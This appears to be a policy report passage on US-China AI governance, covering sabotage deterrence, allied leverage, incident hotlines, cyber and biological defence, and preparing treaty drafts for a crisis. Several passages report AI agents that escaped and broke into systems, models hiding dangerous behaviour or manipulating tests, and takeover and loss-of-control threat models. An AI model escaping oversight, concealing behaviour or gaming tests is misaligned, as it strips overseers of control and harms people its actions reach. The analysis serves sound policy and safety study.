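The proposed limit is fully autonomous AI research, not research in which AI helps people. The difference has become harder to detect since 2025. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and an outsider could hardly tell when the remaining human contribution stopped mattering. Delaney also warns that a government could advance in steps too small to justify a response individually. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can tolerate vagueness. American generals, for example, have never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. But everyone would notice a cyberattack that caused a national blackout, whereas a company could automate its last few researchers' jobs without any visible sign.

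Escalation is the most serious difficulty. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that sabotage may not deter anyone, because a country that stops its project loses the same thing as a country whose project a rival destroys. Suppose finishing the project is worth V, sabotage stops it with probability s, and successful sabotage also does extra harm h. Leaving aside the cost of the project, racing is worth (1 − s)V − sh and stopping is worth nothing. The threat deters only if:

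h > (1 − s)V/s

If sabotage has an 80% chance of success, the threat of it deters a state only if the harm beyond losing the project is more than a quarter of what the project is worth. Without that extra harm, the threat fails unless sabotage is certain to succeed. Mild sabotage is therefore a weak deterrent, but harsher sabotage is more likely to start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a country that refuses to stop. That country must spend time and money protecting its project, and by refusing to negotiate it reveals its intentions. They recommend that rivals agree beforehand on a ladder of responses, so that early steps serve as warnings. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks, at the top of that ladder, would be left.

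There is limited historical evidence that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In the early 1960s, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme and decided against it, even though China did not yet have a bomb. Sabotage can also lead a state to expand its project and hide it, as Iraq did with its nuclear weapons effort after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

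Delaney estimates a roughly 25% chance that MAIM would slow American AI by at least six months. This is the product of three estimates: a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power, a 60% chance that China would then do enough damage to cause the delay, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The 70% looks high, because there is little sign that Beijing considers the race decisive. Lowering it to 30% reduces the result to 11%.

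Delaney's figures also imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). In some of those cases, Americans would move their AI work to better-protected sites, and others could lead to war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and Khoja object that the race creates these dangers, not their proposal. They are right that China could attack even if no one in Washington had endorsed MAIM. MAIM is therefore a useful warning about what a race could provoke, but a poor plan to rely on.

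### Gather allies

The United States and China each lead a group of countries. Washington launched Pax Silica in December 2025, with early partners including Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and Australia. It is meant to secure supplies of minerals, chips and other things that AI needs, and it sets no limits on what members build. The Center for American Progress describes China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as Beijing's answer to Pax Silica. At the organization's launch, Xi promoted open models but also said that AI should stay "secure and controllable". Neither group includes both superpowers, so neither can set a rule for both.

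Middle powers, countries with some influence but no frontier AI industry to match America's or China's, can put pressure on both. The Netherlands has the lithography company ASML, and South Korea has two of the three makers of fast memory. If the two countries together withheld lithography machines and memory, frontier developers everywhere would slow down within a few years.

So far, the United States has put pressure on its allies rather than the other way round. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says that American export controls dragged Japan and the Netherlands "unwillingly" into the dispute with China. South Korea and Japan also depend on the United States for their defence, and the Netherlands is its NATO ally. These countries might cut off a small country that started a reckless project, but it is hard to imagine them cutting off American companies unless much of the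 American public already wanted them to.

A club can nevertheless have influence without a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, issues standards that are not legally binding and publishes lists of countries that fall short. Banks become wary of listed countries, so governments work hard to get off the list. Shlomit Wagman, who chaired the task force's risk group, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) that an AI pact can also work without trust if cheating is easy enough to detect and hurts the cheater enough. But the task force has two advantages that a club of middle powers would lack: both the United States and China are members, and few banks can do without dollars.

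Middle powers can do more to host talks and test models. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests American frontier models, and in 2025 Singapore gathered researchers from both superpowers to agree on priorities for safety research. A network of government AI safety institutes, founded in 2024, includes the United States but not China. Admitting a Chinese institute would give the two sides a place to compare test methods without a summit. Members could also apply common rules to data centres in their own countries, so that companies could not escape American or Chinese rules by moving there.

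### Cooperate on narrow problems

Incident channels are a confidence-building measure, a modest step that lowers the risk of misjudgement between rivals. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It carried written messages, which are harder to misunderstand than speech, and the operators tested it every hour. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship during the 1967 war in the Middle East, Washington used the hotline to explain that it was sending aircraft to help the ship, so that Moscow would not mistake them for an attack.

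The lines between Washington and Beijing have worked less well. The two presidents have had a hotline since 1998, but when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001, American officials struggled for hours to get anyone to answer their calls. China suspended several military channels in August 2022, after the US Speaker of the House visited Taiwan. In February 2023, its defence minister declined a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Beijing has tended to treat communication as a favour it can withdraw, so a line may fail in the kind of crisis it is meant for.

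Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, writes that in September the new AI channel was little more than an open line between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, with no permanent technical staff. Yang thinks the Cold War hotline is the wrong model for most AI risk, because a few states own nuclear weapons and keep them in known places under a chain of command, while AI systems spread through companies and users all over the world. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, Chinese models grew from a small minority of traffic in February to a majority in September. Yang would prefer something closer to infectious disease surveillance.

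Yang's objection is a good reason to add routine reporting, but the hotline is still useful. If the OpenAI agents that escaped in July had broken into a Chinese bank, Beijing would have needed to know quickly whether Washington had ordered the attack. The same technical officials could handle both the hotline and the routine reports. If they exchanged a short report every month, even when nothing had happened, they would know each other before a crisis, and a missing report would be a warning.

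Governments can also restrain themselves in parallel without signing anything. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The two countries removed thousands of weapons from deployment without inspections, although outsiders could never confirm everything Moscow did. It helped that both leaders already wanted to secure these weapons because the Soviet Union was collapsing.

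An AI version would need a restraint that both governments want for their own reasons. The Center for American Progress suggests that Beijing may have such a reason, because an AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule. It thinks Beijing probably fears a rushed American model more than a Chinese one. Wagman proposes that rivals agree on when to slow AI development rather than on how fast it should go. Warning signs could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does on its own, attempts by models to manipulate tests, or an unusual jump in chip use. When a sign appeared, each government would slow certain work by its own companies. Neither could be sure that the other had complied, so this approach suits restraints that require each side to give up little.

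The governments would first have to agree on what counts as dangerous. In September, China's state broadcaster asked in a post for a distinction between a "genuine security threat" and mere technological competition. The Center for American Progress wants the two countries to start with a narrow definition and extend it later. Its proposed working group would include officials, scientists, companies and independent safety groups, and would explore a Chinese suggestion to test jointly for abilities that could cause serious harm.

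Rival states could also work together on some safety research. In a 2025 paper, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Ben Bucknall and colleagues considered the risk that joint work could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival a chance to do harm. They judged that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable. Verification suits joint work especially well because neither side will trust a monitoring device that the other designed alone. Joint tests for dangerous abilities are riskier, since a detailed test of whether an AI system can help with biological weapons can reveal which kinds of help matter most.

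The United States has shared safety technology with an enemy before. In the early 1960s, American officials spoke openly about the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because the United States was safer if Soviet weapons had locks too. Amodei similarly told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's alignment methods. A smaller example comes from the July break-ins, when Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to defend itself after safeguards on closed American models blocked the work. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, described this to the Security Council.

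Scientists from rival states can talk when their governments won't. In 1986, an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences placed American seismographs near a Soviet nuclear test site, which showed that Moscow could accept foreign monitors on its territory. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Companies were free to ignore this agreement, and AI has since taken over much of the work of building its successors. Such talks don't restrain anyone directly, but they produce definitions, methods and personal contacts that officials can use once they are willing to talk.

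The strongest argument against narrow cooperation is that both governments could join every measure while still racing at full speed. Politicians might point to the talks as proof that they were dealing with the danger. But most of these measures are cheap, and a channel that prevents one misunderstanding could justify the cost of all of them. Funders should judge each project by what it produces, such as a tested reporting procedure or a monitoring device that both sides accept, and give little credit for another joint statement.

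### Avoid approaches that undermine each other

The most obvious conflict is between chip controls and cooperation. The Cairo Review argues that American policy has blocked progress towards international safety rules, which cannot work without China. It also warns that Beijing might act against Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced chips, if it thought American companies were close to a decisive advantage. China has less to lose from a halt in production there if it can't buy the best chips anyway.

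In 2026, the two governments set up their AI channel and agreed on "minimum guardrails" while the controls were in force, which suggests that controls do not prevent every form of cooperation. More ambitious cooperation would be harder, because a limit on frontier models would confirm the Chinese suspicion that safety is an excuse to keep China behind.

| Combination | How one undermines the other | What would reduce the conflict |
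|---|---|---|
| Chip controls and safety talks | Beijing suspects that both have the same purpose | Separate negotiators, and a public account of what the controls are for |
| A large lead and MAIM | The further ahead one country is, the earlier its rival may feel forced to act | Visible use of the lead for caution |
| Strong security and MAIM | A well-protected project is harder to see and to disrupt by mild means | Protecting model weights while letting rivals see the size and purpose of data centres |
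| MAIM and an incident channel | A government that sabotages a project won't report it, and the victim may blame sabotage for a real accident | A promise not to interfere with safety systems or give false reports |
| Rival coalitions and shared research | Members come under pressure to avoid the other side's scientists | Safety institutes and meetings open to both groups |

MAIM is the most troublesome option. Delaney notes that anyone who wants it to work should leave data centres somewhat vulnerable and not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity. Weaker security would also help criminals and terrorists steal a model, and it would be a mistake to accept that risk for a form of deterrence that may never work. Delaney recommends research on verification and alignment whichever side of the argument is right.

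The conflict between chip controls and talks is easier to manage. American negotiators can refuse to trade away the controls and still discuss incidents, much as the United States and the Soviet Union signed the 1987 missile treaty despite their dispute over the Soviet radar. The Center for American Progress warns that the AI dialogue could otherwise spend all its time on American complaints about distillation and Chinese complaints about chips.

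## Prepare for harm and for a late agreement

Chip controls and company rules can delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but they can't prevent it for ever. Once one developer has a model that can break into well-defended networks, others will match it, and eventually somebody will release one for anyone to download. Funders can pay for defences before that happens. They can also have treaty text drafted in advance, in case a disaster suddenly makes Washington and Beijing willing to negotiate, because neither will then want to spend a year on drafting.

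### The time before an ability spreads

Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* for the time between when an ability first appears in frontier AI models and when it becomes widely available. During this time, defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do.

The buffer ends because copying an achievement gets cheaper every year, even though reaching the frontier gets more expensive. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch everyone who owns a large plot of land. Governments can therefore restrict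 the few giant clusters at the frontier for some time, but they would need increasingly intrusive surveillance to keep a fixed ability, such as help with making smallpox, from everyone permanently.

Chinese models, many of which are free to download, trail American ones by four to nine months. The buffer is roughly that long, though it could be longer or shorter for a particular ability. It would end at once if someone stole a model, and Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly make models that people already have much better at hacking.

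Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open release, and forecasters can make it start earlier by showing that an ability is coming before any model has it. Toner concluded that the buffer for one ability, helping novices make known pathogens, had already begun when OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of it.

Bernardi and colleagues sort the possible uses of this time into avoiding, defending against and remedying harm. For example, police cooperation could deter some cyberattacks on a power grid, better software could block others, and rehearsed repairs could shorten any blackout. The effects of these measures multiply. If deterrence halves the number of attempts, defences stop half of the rest, and quick repairs halve the damage from each successful attack, the expected harm falls to an eighth of what it would have been.

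People adapt slowly, though. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on smoking after they understood its dangers. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring how well a society could cope with shocks from AI, so that officials can find weak points before attackers do.

### Cyber defence in 2026

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. The models could reach the network but had no password, and had to gain administrator control of its research section. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6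 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

No model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute had expected the harder test to stay unsolved "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

Real attackers would face obstacles that the models did not. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody responded to the intrusion. One important Windows protection was off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But the models worked without human help, and AISI thinks better tools, bigger budgets or a human guide could improve their results.

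The attacks that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sees are much cruder. On 24 November it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers combine ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. One such program, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October. The agency has seen these tools exploit only familiar weaknesses, and it thinks ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks. Defenders can also detect the tools easily, at least until somebody builds stealthier ones.

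Ordinary security therefore still works against the models that criminals can get now, but the December test shows what they may get next. If open models are four to nine months behind, they will reach the level shown in that test between April and September 2027, or sooner, because the two Astra models existed before AISI published its results.

Software makers are using the time to fix flaws. The Linux project alone fixed more than a thousand in October, and in early November British officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*). However, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

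A repair protects only those who install it. Suppose a company installs each repair 30 days after its release. If attackers need 20 days from the release to work out how to exploit the flaw, the company is exposed for 10 days. If AI lets them do it in one day, the company is exposed for 29 days. Attackers may not need to wait for the repair. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw from only a rough idea of it. Open-source projects usually keep a flaw secret while they prepare the repair, but that practice fails if a rumour is enough for attackers to find the flaw.

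Defenders also can't automate as freely as attackers, for reasons Dave Chismon of the NCSC gave in September (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). Software can detect whether an attack got in, but there is often no clear sign that a defence has worked. A failed attack does the attacker little harm, while a bad repair can shut down the business it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve each risky step. Britain is building an AI defence system called Cyber Shield for government networks and essential services, but Chismon warns organisations not to wait for such systems.

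Essential services have the least time to prepare. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts AI-powered attacks on them within two years, and power and water companies often run machinery that is decades old and hard to update. They should start practising now how to work without their computers, because they can organise drills in months, whereas getting new equipment takes years.

### Biological defence

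Biological defence is slower than software repair, which can reach millions of machines overnight, because it depends on laboratories, factories and human bodies. In January 2020, Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, yet no Western regulator authorised a Covid vaccine until December. Governments and vaccine makers have since set a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days. That would be much faster, but if infections doubled every week, 100 cases would still become about two million in that time.

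Protection that works against any pathogen therefore has to come first. Good masks and filtered air help before anyone has identified the disease, and regular sewage testing can reveal an outbreak earlier. Toner, who claims no expertise in biology, also recommends stockpiling protective equipment, developing broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and screening access to materials an attacker would need.

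Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous pathogen. The US government's 2024 screening rules covered only buyers with federal funding, and in May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them. A careful attacker could go to a seller that doesn't check, or use AI to disguise the order. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned toxins had got past screening software. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

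It is harder to tell whether biological defence is keeping up, because nobody can release a pathogen to test a country the way AISI tested a network. Governments can still measure parts of the response, such as how many masks they could deliver in a week. If Toner is right that the buffer has begun, these defences are probably behind, since several take longer to build than the buffer is likely to last.

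The times in the table are rough guesses and assume that money is available.

| Defence | Who has to build it | Time | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster security updates | Software makers and everyone who uses their products | Months; years for industrial machinery | An update can break a working system |
| Backups and repair drills for essential services | Power, water and hospital operators, with public money | Months to 3 years | Spare equipment earns nothing in normal times |
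| AI that defends networks by itself | Governments and security companies | Unknown | Mistakes can be as costly as attacks |
| DNA screening | DNA makers, under laws in every country that has them | 1–2 years | One careless seller is enough |
| Masks and air filters | Governments, employers and building owners | 1–3 years | Stocks expire, and budgets get cut |
| Early detection of outbreaks | Health agencies and laboratories | 2–3 years | Someone has to act on a vague warning |
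| Broad vaccines and antivirals | Drug companies and public funders | 5–10 years or more | The research may fail |

### What these defences leave out

None of this would protect people from a misaligned system more capable than those defending against it. An adaptation buffer exists only if defenders can study an ability before an enemy has it, so there is no buffer if the enemy is the frontier model itself. Defenders would have to rely on weaker AI, or on copies of the same model, which might help it instead. Toner says the argument for adaptation covers misuse by people and is much less reassuring about AI takeover.

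Bernardi and colleagues discuss a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand over more and more decisions to AI. They suggest requiring human approval for the most serious decisions and removing harmful AI systems from important posts. Both measures could help early on, but they depend on people still being able to overrule the systems.

Better defences could slow a less capable runaway AI. When models from four companies reached real systems during tests in 2026, most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords, so ordinary security might have stopped many of the intrusions. But a much stronger system could find unknown flaws, as the Astra models did in AISI's simulation, or persuade an employee to let it in.

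The defences would also do little against a government that uses a lead in AI to dominate its rival or its own citizens. Someone who worries mainly about these dangers should fund alignment research or work on limiting AI development before funding masks.

### Leicht's case against preventive agreements

The policy analyst Anton Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that governments will almost never agree to limit AI before it has done serious harm. One reason is that they want different things. The United States can regulate its own companies and wants little from other countries on AI. Both superpowers would have to reveal secrets to prove they were complying. Middle powers lack leverage, and the superpowers may suspect them of using safety to catch up.

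His second reason is that governments change their minds about AI faster than diplomats can negotiate. Talks may begin with deepfakes and copyright, but by the end leaders may be worried about military power and will then distrust compromises that junior officials made for other reasons. Leicht also notes that few governments fought over an American plan to divide the world into three tiers of access to AI chips. He takes this as evidence that their foreign ministries had not yet understood how much AI might matter.

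Leicht expects agreements to come after a shock, such as a major cyberattack, the spread of dangerous AI to rogue groups, a race that has become too expensive, or mass migration caused by economic disruption. Heads of government would negotiate late at night with improvised teams of advisers, taking one urgent problem at a time. He therefore wants researchers to have short proposals ready, written in the language of the officials who will use them and divided into parts that work separately. He also wants officials in countries that often mediate, such as Switzerland and Qatar, to understand AI well enough to help.

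His historical cases support parts of this.

- **The Washington Naval Treaty.** Leicht argues that it became possible only when Britain could no longer afford the naval race and the United States had little need for more ships. This fits his theory, but battleships took years to build, so governments could wait for the cost to become obvious without losing control of anything.
- **The 2015 Iran nuclear deal.** Leicht likes it because it was narrow and won support from rivals, including China and Russia. But the final talks took 20 months after an interim deal, and Iran had no bomb, so it is also an example of prevention. Experienced inspectors were available from the start. Nobody signed it as a treaty, and the United States left in 2018.
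- **The Treaty of Versailles.** Leicht uses it as a warning that angry leaders can ignore experts and make a disastrous peace. Historians dispute how much the treaty contributed to the fall of German democracy. President Woodrow Wilson also had about 150 scholars preparing for the peace from 1917, so a full drawer doesn't guarantee that leaders will open it.
- **The EU AI Act.** Leicht points out that it nearly failed when politicians woke up to AI halfway through. However, it passed in 2024, and the change of mood added the duties on general-purpose models. Changing perceptions can strengthen a text as well as wreck it.

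Other cases are also mixed evidence. In 1967, the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit before either had put any there, so preventive agreements are possible when neither side badly wants what they forbid. A crisis speeds up narrow agreements much more reliably than broad ones. Countries adopted the convention on reporting nuclear accidents so quickly after Chernobyl partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published guidelines to work from, which is the best evidence for Leicht's drawer. But after Covid, countries took from December 2021 to May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, without the United States, and they left the rules on sharing pathogens and vaccines for later.

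### A crisis that comes too late

Leicht's approach works only if the crisis is bad enough to make governments act but mild enough to leave them in control. One of his examples is the spread of superintelligence to rogue groups, which assumes that somebody has already built it and kept it under control. By then, it would be too late for a treaty like MIRI's to serve its purpose.

The chance of a warning that comes in time depends heavily on how long AI is dangerous but still controllable. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year of a shock that would lead governments to negotiate. If the period lasts two years, the chance of at least one such shock is 1 − 0.8² = 36%. If rapid self-improvement shortens it to six months, the chance is about 11%. People who expect a sudden leap should therefore not rely on a warning, and should put more effort into preventive limits or alignment research.

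A crisis can also produce the wrong agreement. If a chatbot helped terrorists, for example, leaders might agree to license every public release but ignore the models that companies use internally. Lawfare criticizes a release-based approach in the United States for the same omission. A prepared text could cover internal models and expire after a few months unless both governments renewed it, giving them a chance to correct mistakes made in anger.

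### What must exist before the crisis

Leaders quickly lose interest in signing a treaty once a crisis leaves the news. Suppose the chance that they are still willing to sign halves every three months. If work starts on the day of the crisis, a text that takes a year to write has about a 6% chance of being ready in time, and an existing draft that needs only three months of changes has a 50% chance. Equipment that takes two years to develop has about a 0.4% chance. Preparation should therefore start with the useful work that takes longest.

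| Preparation | Time needed | Value if no treaty ever comes |
|---|---|---|
| Draft texts | 3–12 months each, then regular updates | Low, though parts could become national law |
| Tested verification equipment | None for basic inspections; up to 2 years for one chip attachment; several years for most other tools | Medium: useful for national rules and export controls |
| Trained officials | 1–3 years | High: they can test models and investigate accidents |
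| Working contacts | Days for a phone line, years for trust | Medium: fewer misunderstandings in a crisis |

**Draft texts** take little work to write, so their low value without a treaty is a weak reason not to write them. MIRI's draft is a good source of clauses but too broad to negotiate in one night. A more useful set of drafts might include a duty to report escaped models, a 90-day freeze on the largest training runs, and an exchange of technical teams. Each should work if leaders reject the other two. The freeze should come with a list of data centres and instructions for switching them off, because inspectors could verify a shutdown with today's methods. Lawyers in both countries should check the translations, since the two sides can easily understand a word like "control" differently without noticing.

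**Verification equipment** takes the longest to prepare, so Scher and Thiergart want engineers to start early on the chip attachment and on computers that both sides trust. They also discuss ways for inspectors to prove that the model they tested is the one a company uses, and training AI systems to refuse to help anyone break an agreement. They think this training is probably feasible for the models of 2024 after a few years of work, but may be extremely hard for much more capable ones. Many of the same tools could enforce national rules, so funders should prefer those that an American or European regulator would want even without a treaty. Testers also need to try to fool the equipment before a crisis, because neither government will trust it otherwise.

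**Trained officials** are probably the best investment of the four for someone who doubts that a treaty will come. After signing the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, governments spent four years preparing the organisation that would inspect it, but they may have only weeks to do the same for an AI treaty. Until then, a few dozen people who can read a training record, inspect a data centre and explain both to a president could work for a national testing institute. Salaries are the main obstacle, because AI companies pay such people far more than governments do.

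**Working contacts** already exist outside government. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue between American and Chinese specialists on AI and national security since October 2019. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, members of both delegations examine whether their countries could work together against misuse of AI by such groups. Such misuse is a sensible subject for a first crisis agreement, because neither government wants terrorists to have dangerous AI abilities. Contacts should include engineers as well as retired diplomats, with several people on each side so that one resignation doesn't end them.

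### Events that should change the plan

Funders should decide in advance which events would make them move money, because after a frightening month even a small gesture can look like a breakthrough. The events below would change either the chance of a treaty or how much it would help.

| Event | Move effort | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Washington or Beijing formally proposes a numerical limit on frontier development to the other | Strongly towards treaty work | Diplomats can bargain over terms, and drafts become useful at once |
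| The United States offers looser chip controls in exchange for limits | Towards | Beijing would gain something it wants |
| Engineers from both countries test a monitoring device together | Towards verification | Each side would learn what the other accepts |
| An AI accident kills many people, and both governments blame the technology | Strongly towards, for a few months | Leaders may sign a prepared text |
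| The same accident, but each government blames the other | Towards hotlines, away from broad limits | Fear would strengthen the race |
| Several companies' models hide dangerous behaviour, and nobody can correct it | Towards | Safety work without a treaty would look less promising |
| Either government cancels the AI dialogue or ignores the incident channel in an emergency | Away | Governments that won't talk can't negotiate limits |
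| A cluster too small for inspectors to find can train a dangerous model | Away from compute limits, towards defences | Cheating would become very hard to detect |
| An open-weight model matches the Astra models at hacking | Towards cyber defence | The buffer for that ability would be over |
| Alignment methods keep working on much more capable models under hostile outside tests | Away | A treaty would add less safety |

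Joint statements that AI should be safe are not evidence for or against a coming treaty, because governments have signed several without slowing AI development. Trump and Xi could take a small but real step when they meet in Miami by agreeing on what counts as a reportable incident.

The months after a disaster are too short for a normal grant application. A funder who wants to use them should set aside money now, name the people who can spend it, and agree with them which drafts they would take to which officials on the first day.
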